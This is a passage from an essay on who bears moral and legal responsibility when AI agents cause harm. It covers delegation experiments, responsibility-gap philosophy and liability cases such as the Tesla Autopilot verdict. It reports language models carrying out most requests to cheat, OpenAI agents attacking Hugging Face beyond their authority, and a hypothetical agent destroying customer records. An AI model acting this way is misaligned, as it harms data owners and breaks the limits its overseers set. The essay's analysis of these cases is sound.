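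The recipients differed much more in how often they complied. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task, though these rates may not hold for newer models. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty did.

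Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people became more cooperative when artificial agents acted for them in a game about averting a shared loss. The game doesn't require anyone to lie, so a vague instruction provides less of a moral excuse. The paper also cites work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person.

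### Should juries rely on these judgements?

Courts often decide questions of causation by common sense, as Carro and Lagnado point out. This approach has some merit. Participants in the bank experiments paid attention to who chose the crime, and many explained their ratings by what each party intended or could foresee. Philosophers also consider these factors relevant. A legal rule that treated Brown's vague request the same as an order to rob a bank would rightly seem unfair.

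But the same participants halved Brown's causal rating when they read that the AI had two parts, which has no bearing on what he did. A jury's verdict on the manager in the storage case should not depend on whether the vendor's expert witness describes a planner and an executor, or on whether the agent has a friendly name.

Jurors might also blame an AI that can't legally be at fault, and then have to decide what to do with its share of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested this with 199 people in the US who acted as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases, one of them about an AI that deleted a business's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants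 that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

One participant assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the shares became 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. The deployer's share fell even though it had deployed the AI. If the loss was $100,000 and the court reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the change would reduce the victim's compensation by $15,000. In places where any fault bars a victim from compensation, a victim with even a 1% share could receive nothing.

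Participants moved some of the AI's fault to the victim or the user in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. That figure assumes the deployer should take on all of the AI's share, which not everybody would accept. If the three remaining shares should instead grow in proportion, the figure is 27%. Some of that may be inconsistency, since people rarely give exactly the same percentages twice.

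Nguyen and colleagues' data also suggest that people are fairly good at judging who is more at fault but poor at judging by how much. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When these answers counted more heavily against one party than another, participants gave that party at least as much of the fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. When the answers were identical for two parties, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random.

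So juries are probably more reliable on questions about conduct than on percentages. In the storage case, they could decide whether the manager should have asked for a list of volumes and whether the deployer should have withheld deletion rights. They should also know before they start that the AI can't bear fault, so they don't have to reassign its share later. This might reduce the harm to victims, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test it.

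People gave Brown 37 fewer points of blame for asking only for money than for ordering the hacking, and Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that people cheat more when they can leave the method unstated. If courts followed the public's intuition, they would reward users for not saying what they wanted. The lower blame is fair to somebody who had no reason to expect a crime, but too generous to somebody who expected one and kept the request vague for that reason.

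## Is anyone morally responsible when an agent chooses a harmful means?

Sometimes an agent causes harm that nobody had reason to expect. Blaming the user or anyone else then seems unfair, although the harm is just as bad as if it had been foreseeable. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for it.

The cloud-storage case is a poor example so far because the manager, the deployer and the developer could each have taken an obvious precaution. In a better version, the manager forbids the agent to delete anything and reads its plan, the deployer gives it no deletion rights, and the developer has tested the model at length for destructive behaviour. The agent then moves the customer records to a cheaper type of storage that the provider empties every 30 days, and the records are gone before anybody notices. In this version,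 no reasonable person would have thought to check for this.

### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual view that responsibility requires knowledge and control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

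Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Human supervision often doesn't solve the problem, since a machine may act too fast or have more information than its supervisor. If nobody has enough control, it is unjust to hold anybody responsible. Matthias also thinks society can't do without such machines, so it has to deal with this gap in responsibility.

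Most AI agents don't learn in quite this way, because their models usually stay the same while they work, but they are still hard to predict. A more doubtful part of the argument is in a footnote, where Matthias concedes that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts go wrong but dismisses this as useless for assigning responsibility, because a statistic can't rule out a particular error. Yet deployers can have this kind of knowledge about agents. They can estimate how often an agent makes serious mistakes, even if they can't predict which mistake it will make.

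Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out each party who might be responsible. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are not to blame if they warned buyers that it might attack the wrong targets. A machine that makes its own choices may also make ones its programmers never intended, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Nor is the blame with the commander, who did not choose the target. Blaming the weapon makes little sense because it is hard to see how anyone could punish it. Sparrow adds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

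The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the one about the commander. He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon would be like firing long-range artillery, and that the commander would be responsible for shells that landed in the wrong place. He thinks a fully autonomous weapon is different because its actions come from ends that it has, in some sense, chosen, and he holds that nobody else can be responsible for what such an agent does. The storage agent chose how to cut the bill, but the manager decided that the bill should fall, so its case seems closer to artillery.

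Sparrow's claim is also too strong for agents that do have ends of their own. If a manager hires a contractor with a long record of destroying data, the contractor's free choices do not excuse the manager.

### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow are mostly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken. The examples in the last column apply this scheme to the storage case.

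| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | A gap in the storage case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the loss |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | The manager can't tell customers why the agent moved their records |
| Public accountability | Explaining a public body's actions to the public | The records belong to a city, and a private vendor's staff made the choices that mattered |
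| Active responsibility | Working towards shared goals, including preventing harm | The engineers look only at cost, and nobody sees protecting the records as their job |

These gaps can occur separately. In the original case, three parties were to blame for being careless, yet the company might still be unable to explain why its agent treated the volume as unused. In the careful version, nobody seems to be at fault, but customers could still get a full explanation from a good trace.

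Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that the culpability gap predates learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies have long caused harms that no single person could have foreseen or stopped. AI adds more parties, and reasoning that none of them can easily inspect. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that better explanations of AI models or new liability rules would be enough by themselves. They want designers to fit the whole system of people and machines to human reasons and abilities, an approach known as meaningful human control.

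### Is choosing to use the agent enough?

A common reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people choose to use an unpredictable system and can be held responsible for that choice. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce its risks. The vehicle injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted. She is plainly to blame, so the vehicle's autonomy does not excuse carelessness, let alone malice.

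Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer had already made this point about negligence, and they deny that responsibility gaps arise. Königs leaves the possibility open but asks those who believe in such gaps to describe one. They would have to find human behaviour that is blameless when an autonomous system causes damage but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused the same damage.

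This reply deals with the original storage case, where being surprised by the agent does not protect the manager, the deployer or the developer from criticism.

Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone was careful. We would call it an accident if a faulty cooling fan had destroyed the records despite everyone's precautions, but we would blame a human contractor who had moved them without reading the provider's terms. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, uses the second kind of comparison to define a responsibility gap, which exists when nobody is responsible for what a machine did but a person who had done the same thing would have been.

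So whether the careful version contains a gap depends on whether we compare the agent with a fan or with a contractor. Königs objects that the comparison with a person is too vague, since we can imagine a person who has an excuse as easily as one who doesn't. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but when an agent takes over a job in which a person could have been at fault, customers will naturally compare it with a person.

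Himmelreich himself denies that lack of control creates a responsibility gap. On his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in every relevantly similar situation in which they gave a certain order, and in none in which they didn't. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a region doesn't control which target it bombs, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another. But the commander controls whether there is any risk of a bombing. Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies but is obviously responsible.

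Himmelreich says that the killer's responsibility is based on control over the risk, whereas most people would say that the killer is responsible for the particular victim's death. His reason is that three attractive claims can't all be true: that the commander has no control over the particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that the commander is responsible for that bombing. He rejects the third. Philosophers who believe in moral luck reject the second, and others reject the first by using a weaker definition of control.

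The manager in the careful version controls the risk in the same way, since this kind of risk would not exist without the agent. That control gives customers grounds to ask why the manager took the risk. In Himmelreich's example, a mountain rescue commander orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for the decision but may have done nothing wrong. Blame also depends on factors such as the available evidence and the duties of the role. If the manager had good reason to think the chance of serious data loss was 1 in 10,000, and a human administrator would have been no safer, using the agent was a reasonable choice.

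Himmelreich limits his argument to commanders who could have chosen not to deploy the weapon. This limit matters in offices because an employee whose company requires staff to use agents has little control even over the risk. Customers should direct their questions to whoever made the rule.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They accept that some harms are blameless, and where blame is appropriate, they assign it indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the real problem as ensuring that a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. That seems right, but there is no agreed figure for how often a storage agent may lose somebody's data, or for how much testing is enough. Until people agree on a standard of care, they will often disagree about whether someone was careless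 in a particular case, and Königs's reply depends on the answer.

Philosophers disagree about whether any remaining responsibility gap would matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can escape blame will take less care. Königs answers that taking less care would not let anyone escape blame, because a gap could arise only if everyone had taken enough care. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for a harm even if they are not to blame for it.

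Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it makes no sense to believe in responsibility gaps and be indifferent to them. But Königs had already said that if "gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, his claim is that there are no gaps, so this part of the dispute is mostly about what "gap" means.

### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) thinks, contrary to Matthias and Sparrow, that AI makes too many people responsible, rather than too few. He begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to treat the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. He owes the family an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

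In Kiener's account of strict moral answerability, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that type. They remain answerable even if they did everything the duty required.

Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. Parents who can't take their children to the beach today have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, after the accident, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians becomes a reason to answer to the family. Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect from people like the driver, but does not regard this argument as a proof.

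Many people can meet these conditions when AI causes harm. In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car crashes for two reasons. Carol's software misclassifies a gap in the fog as clear weather and speeds up, and Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither problem alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because responsibility is not divided between them. But if Dan's settings cause a crash that Carol's backup program would otherwise have caused, only Dan is answerable. This agrees with the earlier verdict that Billy did not break the bottle, because his rock arrived too late.

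In the careful storage case, the manager, the deployer and the developer all contributed to the loss, and all had some duty to protect data. The two companies may include dozens more such people. Kiener sees a dilemma, because the customers can't question everyone and singling out a few would be unjust. He suggests that people can volunteer to answer for the loss, which lets others hold them responsible without being arbitrary.

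The dilemma may be milder than Kiener thinks. He accepts that people who bear more responsibility may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it can be right to approach them first. The customers could also start with whoever holds the trace, because that person is most likely to know what happened.

One can object that Sparrow wanted somebody to blame, whereas Kiener identifies people who owe an explanation. Kiener responds by asking what blame would add once people had answered properly, though he accepts that it may be warranted if their answers reveal a fault. Matthias could not easily raise the same objection, because he counts people as responsible if they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or if they rightly attract resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. Kiener finds plenty of people who owe an explanation, and leaves open whether anyone deserves resentment.

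### Taking responsibility for someone else's choice

People sometimes expect those who build machines to apologise for what the machines do, as parents apologise when their child breaks a window. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, even if they are not to blame for the harm these systems cause. *Moral entanglement* (Goetze 2021) explains that taking responsibility can mean accepting fault, taking on obligations, or fulfilling them.

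In the careful version, the developer's engineers were not at fault, so it would be dishonest for them to say they were. They could still help recover the records, warn other customers and train the model to check a provider's terms before moving data. Helping in this way is a moral counterpart to the employer's paying for the electrician's mistake. It is harder to see what the duty requires of a junior engineer who worked on one small part of the model and cannot change the product.

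According to Himmelreich, the philosopher Sven Nyholm proposes treating the human and the machine as collaborators in a hierarchy, in which one works under the other's supervision and authority. Nyholm admits that he doesn't offer a complete theory. The idea fits a manager who supervises an agent better than one who comes back after twenty hours to see what it has done. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, describe responsible action as something that humans and machines produce together. This is plausible as a description of how the work gets done, but it leaves open whom the storage company's customers should complain to.

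List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups are responsible for what they do, in addition to any responsibility their members have. If so, a company could be to blame for a harm even if each person in it deserved very little blame.

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox asks whether a group can still be held responsible when some of its members are AI agents. A company can understand that an action is wrong because the people in it can. But Storrs-Fox argues that the company is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires people in the right roles. If an agent moves the records overnight and no person takes part in the decision, the company might not be culpable for the move.

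Storrs-Fox doubts that we can always avoid this problem by blaming the human staff as a separate group, because such a group may not always exist. A company's left-handed employees are not a group with its own goals, and they wouldn't become one if AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees.

This view seems to let a company escape blame by removing people from its decisions. Storrs-Fox answers that regulators and company leaders should keep people in the right places. Another answer follows from Königs's point about carelessness. The people who decided to let an agent handle irreplaceable data with nobody involved may have been careless.

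### Could the agent itself be responsible?

Corporations show that something other than a human might bear responsibility. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) tentatively argues that AI systems could also qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. The abilities that matter most in this debate are understanding moral reasons, answering for one's conduct, and being open to sanctions.

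Language-model agents have changed the argument about understanding most. Storrs-Fox compares AI systems with a dog that dirties a carpet. The owner may be annoyed, but the dog isn't guilty of anything, because it can't grasp moral matters. According to Storrs-Fox, many recent authors think the same of current and near-future AI systems.

Unlike dogs, many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face noted that an action was outside their authority, and at least one refused to take part. If we take their notes at face value, the others knew they were breaking a rule and carried on, which would make a person more blameworthy. A sceptic would say that the model produced the kind of sentence people write in such situations, without grasping why permission matters.

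A developer could partly test this by giving the storage agent hundreds of versions of the job, changing only whether the data are replaceable, whom they belong to and what the owner has agreed to. If the agent's choices reliably followed these differences, even in unfamiliar settings, it would be responding to moral reasons in one clear sense. But no test of behaviour could convince anyone who thinks that moral understanding also requires consciousness or caring about people.

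Agents do less well at answering for their conduct. They can explain any action on request, but the explanation may not match what caused it, and their written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of those causes. The lorry driver also has to assure the family that he shares their values and will act on them. An agent that keeps no memory of the run can give the same assurance, but only the developer or the deployer can do much to make it true.

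Sanctioning an agent is the hardest part of holding it responsible. Sparrow considers whether a robot with something like desires could be punished by frustrating them, but he expects even sophisticated AI to fall between a determined system and a full moral agent. A developer can retrain a model that misbehaves, but like a repair, this changes its behaviour whether or not the model deserves the change. It is also unclear whether the developer should sanction the agent or the model. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one model, so sanctioning the model would probably also sanction the agent that refused.

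The case against blaming today's agents is therefore still stronger, though it now relies less on their lack of understanding.

Some people object to calling AI responsible because doing so gives humans an excuse. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) thinks the most pressing danger is that military commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgement. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that people use computers as scapegoats. Experiments have given mixed results on whether blaming an AI reduces the blame on its company.

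The excuse would be a bad one even if the agent were to blame, because it assumes that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out. Kiener rejects that assumption. A burglar is not half as guilty because he had a partner. If the storage agent deserved blame for destroying the records, the manager who approved the clean-up without looking would still deserve just as much.

Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, discusses List's proposal that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or somebody has agreed to take on liability for it. Da Silva thinks the demand for moral AI is too onerous, because moral AI is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check an AI's quality. He also argues that the liability agreements could fill a responsibility gap only by relying on rules for group responsibility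 that we have independent reasons to accept. If so, society may be able to deal with harmful agents without first deciding whether they are moral agents.

### Blame spread thinly, or put in the wrong place

People can also fail to assign blame properly when somebody is at fault. The problem of many hands, for example, made it hard to blame anyone for the Therac-25 overdoses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace this problem to work by Dennis Thompson in 1980 and Mark Bovens in 1998. Nissenbaum's 1996 article applied it to computing.

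The manager's instruction might be slightly vague, the deployer's permissions slightly broad and the developer's tests slightly incomplete, each by no more than is usual in the industry. Together, these small faults could destroy every customer's records. Blaming each person only for a small fault seems to assign far too little blame for such a large loss, but blaming each of them for the whole loss seems too harsh.

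Storrs-Fox finds the same pattern in Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the health service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients. Many people made mistakes, and each may deserve only a little blame for something appalling. Storrs-Fox therefore wants to blame the state and the health service as well as the individuals. Königs sets aside the problem of many hands, and his argument about incentives is weaker in such cases, because people who expect only mild blame, shared with their colleagues, have little reason to be more careful than those colleagues.

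In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish described an opposite mistake, in which too much blame falls on one person. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control.

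A responsibility gap can turn into a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing John Danaher, note that people who can't find a legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. They may choose the person who clicked "approve" because that person is easy to find.

Whether someone who approves hundreds of an agent's actions is in a crumple zone depends on what they could have done differently. They have plenty of control by Himmelreich's strict definition, but they often lack knowledge and the time to acquire it. The paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, which suggests this. Sparrow raises a similar doubt about whether a fighter pilot who relies on an AI to label aircraft as friend or foe is responsible for firing when the label is wrong.

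If a clerk's whole job is to approve requests from other people's agents, and the clerk could have prevented a loss only by studying 300 technical commands in an afternoon, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. The manager in the original storage case has a weaker excuse. They relied on the agent's description of the storage as "unused", but they also wrote the instruction, stood to gain from a lower bill and could have asked for a list. Someone who switches off a readable warning to save time has no such excuse.

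### Less credit for the same risk of blame

The manager might also complain that using an agent earns them less praise when things go well but can leave them with just as much blame when things go badly. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative AI creates this asymmetry. Someone who uses it to write a good article deserves less praise than if they had written it unaided, because the article took less effort and skill. But if the article is false or harmful, they can deserve just as much blame, since publishing it unchecked is careless no matter who wrote it.

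The same seems true of agents. A manager who typed one sentence deserves little praise if the storage agent cuts the bill by a third, but if the agent destroys the records, the manager is to blame for not asking what it would delete.

However, the praise here is for finding the saving, while the blame is for failing to check. Much of the asymmetry disappears when we consider praise and blame for checking alone. A manager who checked every volume deserves credit for that, even though the agent found the saving, and one who checked nothing deserves criticism even if the records happened to survive. The asymmetry can also arise without AI, because a manager who hires a consultant to cut costs is in much the same position.

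Defenders could reply that people notice a lost database but hardly ever notice one that a careful check saved. That is true of most organisations, but the problem lies in how they hand out rewards and punishments, which managers can change by recording who caught an error and promoting people for it.

Using an agent can also take skill. A mathematician who picks the right problem and recognises a promising approach in pages of output deserves some credit for the proof. In the careful storage case, by contrast, the manager deserves little credit or blame for the means the agent chose, because they neither picked it nor could have foreseen it.

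### What are people disagreeing about?

Some of these disputes are about facts that investigators can check, such as whether the developer had seen agents move data to unsafe places, how often this happened in tests and whether anyone told the deployer. What people can foresee also changes. Once one company has lost its records in storage that deletes its contents automatically, and has told others, the next company can't claim that nobody could have foreseen the loss. This kind of responsibility gap may therefore close after the first accident.

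Agents will still find other harmful means, and people will still disagree about whether someone who expected trouble only in general terms is to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing responsibility gaps with two concepts that are more precise, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Separating problems of knowledge from problems of control would at least help investigators see which facts they need.

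Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. In the careful version, we assume that nobody could have foreseen the loss. If blame exists to make people take care, there is no gap in responsibility, because everyone took care. If it exists to get explanations for the people harmed, there is no gap either, because they have many people to ask. But if blame expresses justified resentment towards a wrongdoer, there is a gap, because the customers have no wrongdoer to resent.

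Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the debate to this older question of how much attitudes such as resentment should matter in a theory of responsibility. The answer can affect even the careless version of the storage case. According to Königs, Danaher holds that negligence alone does not justify retributive blame, the kind that calls for the wrongdoer to suffer. On that view, there could still be a gap even though all three parties were negligent.

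The purpose of blame matters most when somebody has died. Sparrow thinks that killing enemies when nobody can be responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments. He also argues that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons. That is a good reason to choose the weapon that kills fewer civilians, but it does nothing for the relatives of civilians who are still killed. If Kiener is right, those relatives can at least demand an explanation from the people who built and deployed the weapon.

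## Whom does the law hold liable for what an agent does?

The customers in the storage case may want money as well as an explanation, and a court can award them money without settling the philosophical disagreements. The customers can't sue the agent, so they have to connect their loss to a human or a company, which lawyers do in five main ways. Suppose the manager works for the company and the deployer is a separate firm that sells the agent as a service.

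| Route | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Why an agent's choice causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant breached a duty of care, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Nobody foresaw the particular step |
| Product liability | A defect or a missing warning caused the harm | The same product behaves well in most runs |
| Employer-like liability | Someone working for the defendant did wrong in the course of the job | The law expects that someone to be a person |
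| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to the claimant | Victims often have no contract with the developer |
| Crime | The defendant did a prohibited act with the required state of mind | The agent acted, and perhaps no human had that state of mind |

### How much did anyone have to foresee?

Judges were ruling on harm caused in unforeseen ways long before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The lamp exploded, which nobody could have predicted, and burned him. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there.

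On this approach, the deployer need not have foreseen which volume the agent would delete, or why. Lost data is a foreseeable result of letting an agent rearrange a company's storage, even in the careful version, where the agent moved the records to storage that automatically deletes its contents. The defendants would probably still win the careful version because they took reasonable care, not because the loss was unforeseeable.

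The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction. Suppose that listing the volumes takes $50 of staff time and cuts the risk of a $200,000 loss from 5% to 1%. The list saves $8,000 on average, so skipping it is negligent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blame has similar ingredients, but it starts from what the manager actually believed, while negligence law asks what a reasonable person would have known.

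The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that what counts as reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards are more settled, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

Causation can be harder to prove than carelessness. A civil claimant usually has to show that proper care would, more likely than not, have prevented the loss, which means a probability of necessity above 1/2. Unless the carelessness also prevents some losses, this requires that it more than doubled the risk. The vague instruction in the rerun experiment tripled the risk, from 10% to 30%, so a claim based on that instruction could succeed if the court trusted the estimate.

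Now suppose the developer's poor testing raised the risk from 2% to 3%. Among 10,000 companies using the agent, 300 lose their records instead of 200. The developer's carelessness caused 100 of the losses, but each company can show only a one-in-three chance that its own loss was one of them, so all 300 claims fail. Courts have made exceptions to this rule in some medical and toxic-exposure cases, and agents used by thousands of companies could create pressure for another.

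Customers who never dealt with the developer may also have difficulty suing it for negligence, because English courts and many US states restrict such claims for purely financial losses. Courts have disagreed about whether deleted data count as damaged property.

### Defective products and the Tesla verdict

In a product liability case, the claimant has to show that the product was defective, not that its maker was careless. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the two tests that Florida courts use. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

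An agent that deletes the only copy of something once in a thousand runs might fail either test. Ordinary users would not expect such a deletion, and a confirmation step is an obvious alternative design. The claimant would still need evidence that the confirmation step reduces such deletions without making the agent much less useful. Running the agent repeatedly with and without the step could provide that evidence. In the United States, the claimant may also have to persuade the court that software is a product.

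The Chamber wrote its brief to support Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The jury in that case had to divide fault between a person and the maker of an automated system, though the system was driver assistance and not an AI agent. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla with Autopilot through a Florida intersection at about 62 miles per hour while reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted where Autopilot worked, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane.

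In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The first two awards total $42.6 million and represent Tesla's 33% share of the loss. The whole loss was therefore about $129.1 million, and McGee's 67% share was about $86.5 million.

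What the victims receive depends on the type of liability as well as the percentages. Under several liability, which Florida mostly uses, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect everything from either defendant, who can then try to recover the other's share. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs, but suppose he had not and could pay only $10 million:

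| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla pays | $42.6 million | $119.1 million |
| The driver pays | $10 million | $10 million |
| The victims go without | $76.5 million | Nothing |

When one defendant can't pay, several liability leaves the victims with the shortfall, while joint liability shifts it to a defendant who can pay. California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and suffering.

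Joint liability also makes victims less dependent on an uncertain percentage. Nobody calculated Tesla's 33% with a formula. If the car's design and the driver's conduct were both necessary for the crash, the Shapley value would assign each party half, and Tesla would owe $22 million more. Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors were better at judging who was more at fault than by how much, which is a reason to protect victims from errors in the split. The objection is that a company found 33% responsible could pay almost the whole bill simply because it is rich.

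The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is still before the federal appeals court. The Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that McGee overrode the safety features by pressing the accelerator. That is a strong argument for giving him most of the fault, as the jury did, but a weaker one for giving Tesla none, because a maker can foresee that drivers will stop paying attention when a car does part of the driving.

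The shares affect the punitive damages too. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or cut punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the loss, but $387 million if based on the whole loss, which is too high to reduce the award.

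### When the company answers as if it had acted itself

Like the electrician's employer, a company may have to pay for an employee's wrong even if the company was careful. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company would be liable if writers it hired published false summaries, so excusing it when an AI writes them would reward it for replacing the writers.

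Employers are normally liable only for what employees do in the course of their work, but this can include acts the employer has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a bus driver blocked a rival's bus against explicit orders, and the company still had to pay because he was doing its business in a forbidden way. OpenAI's instructions did not allow its agents to attack Hugging Face, but this may not excuse OpenAI, because the agents were similarly trying to complete, or cheat on, the test it had given them.

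Courts have mostly reached this kind of result without treating the AI as an employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline argued, as Schneier notes, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Its decision does not bind other courts.

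A Munich court went further on 28 May 2026, after Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check them. It therefore didn't matter that nobody at Google had chosen the words. The court only ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, which German law allows without proof of fault. Damages usually require such proof. The ruling is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026), and Google reportedly planned to appeal (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

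*Mobley v. Workday* could extend liability beyond the company using the AI to the company that supplied it. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against him. In 2024 a US federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers, because they had handed it part of their hiring. The legal agent on this theory is Workday, a company that can be sued, although PYMNTS describes the tool as the agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

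Suing for breach of contract can be simpler for people who have a contract. If the storage company promised its customers to keep their records safe, it may have broken that promise even if it was careful. The deployer may also have promised to compensate the company, or capped what it would pay. Such agreements can move the cost between businesses, but PYMNTS reports that they don't bind consumers or regulators. A customer who can't sue the developer for breach of contract also isn't bound by any cap the developer negotiated with somebody else.

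### Hacking that no human ordered

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have been a crime if a person had done it. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Its best-known offence requires that somebody intentionally access a computer without authorisation. One version covers damage caused recklessly, but the access still has to be intentional.

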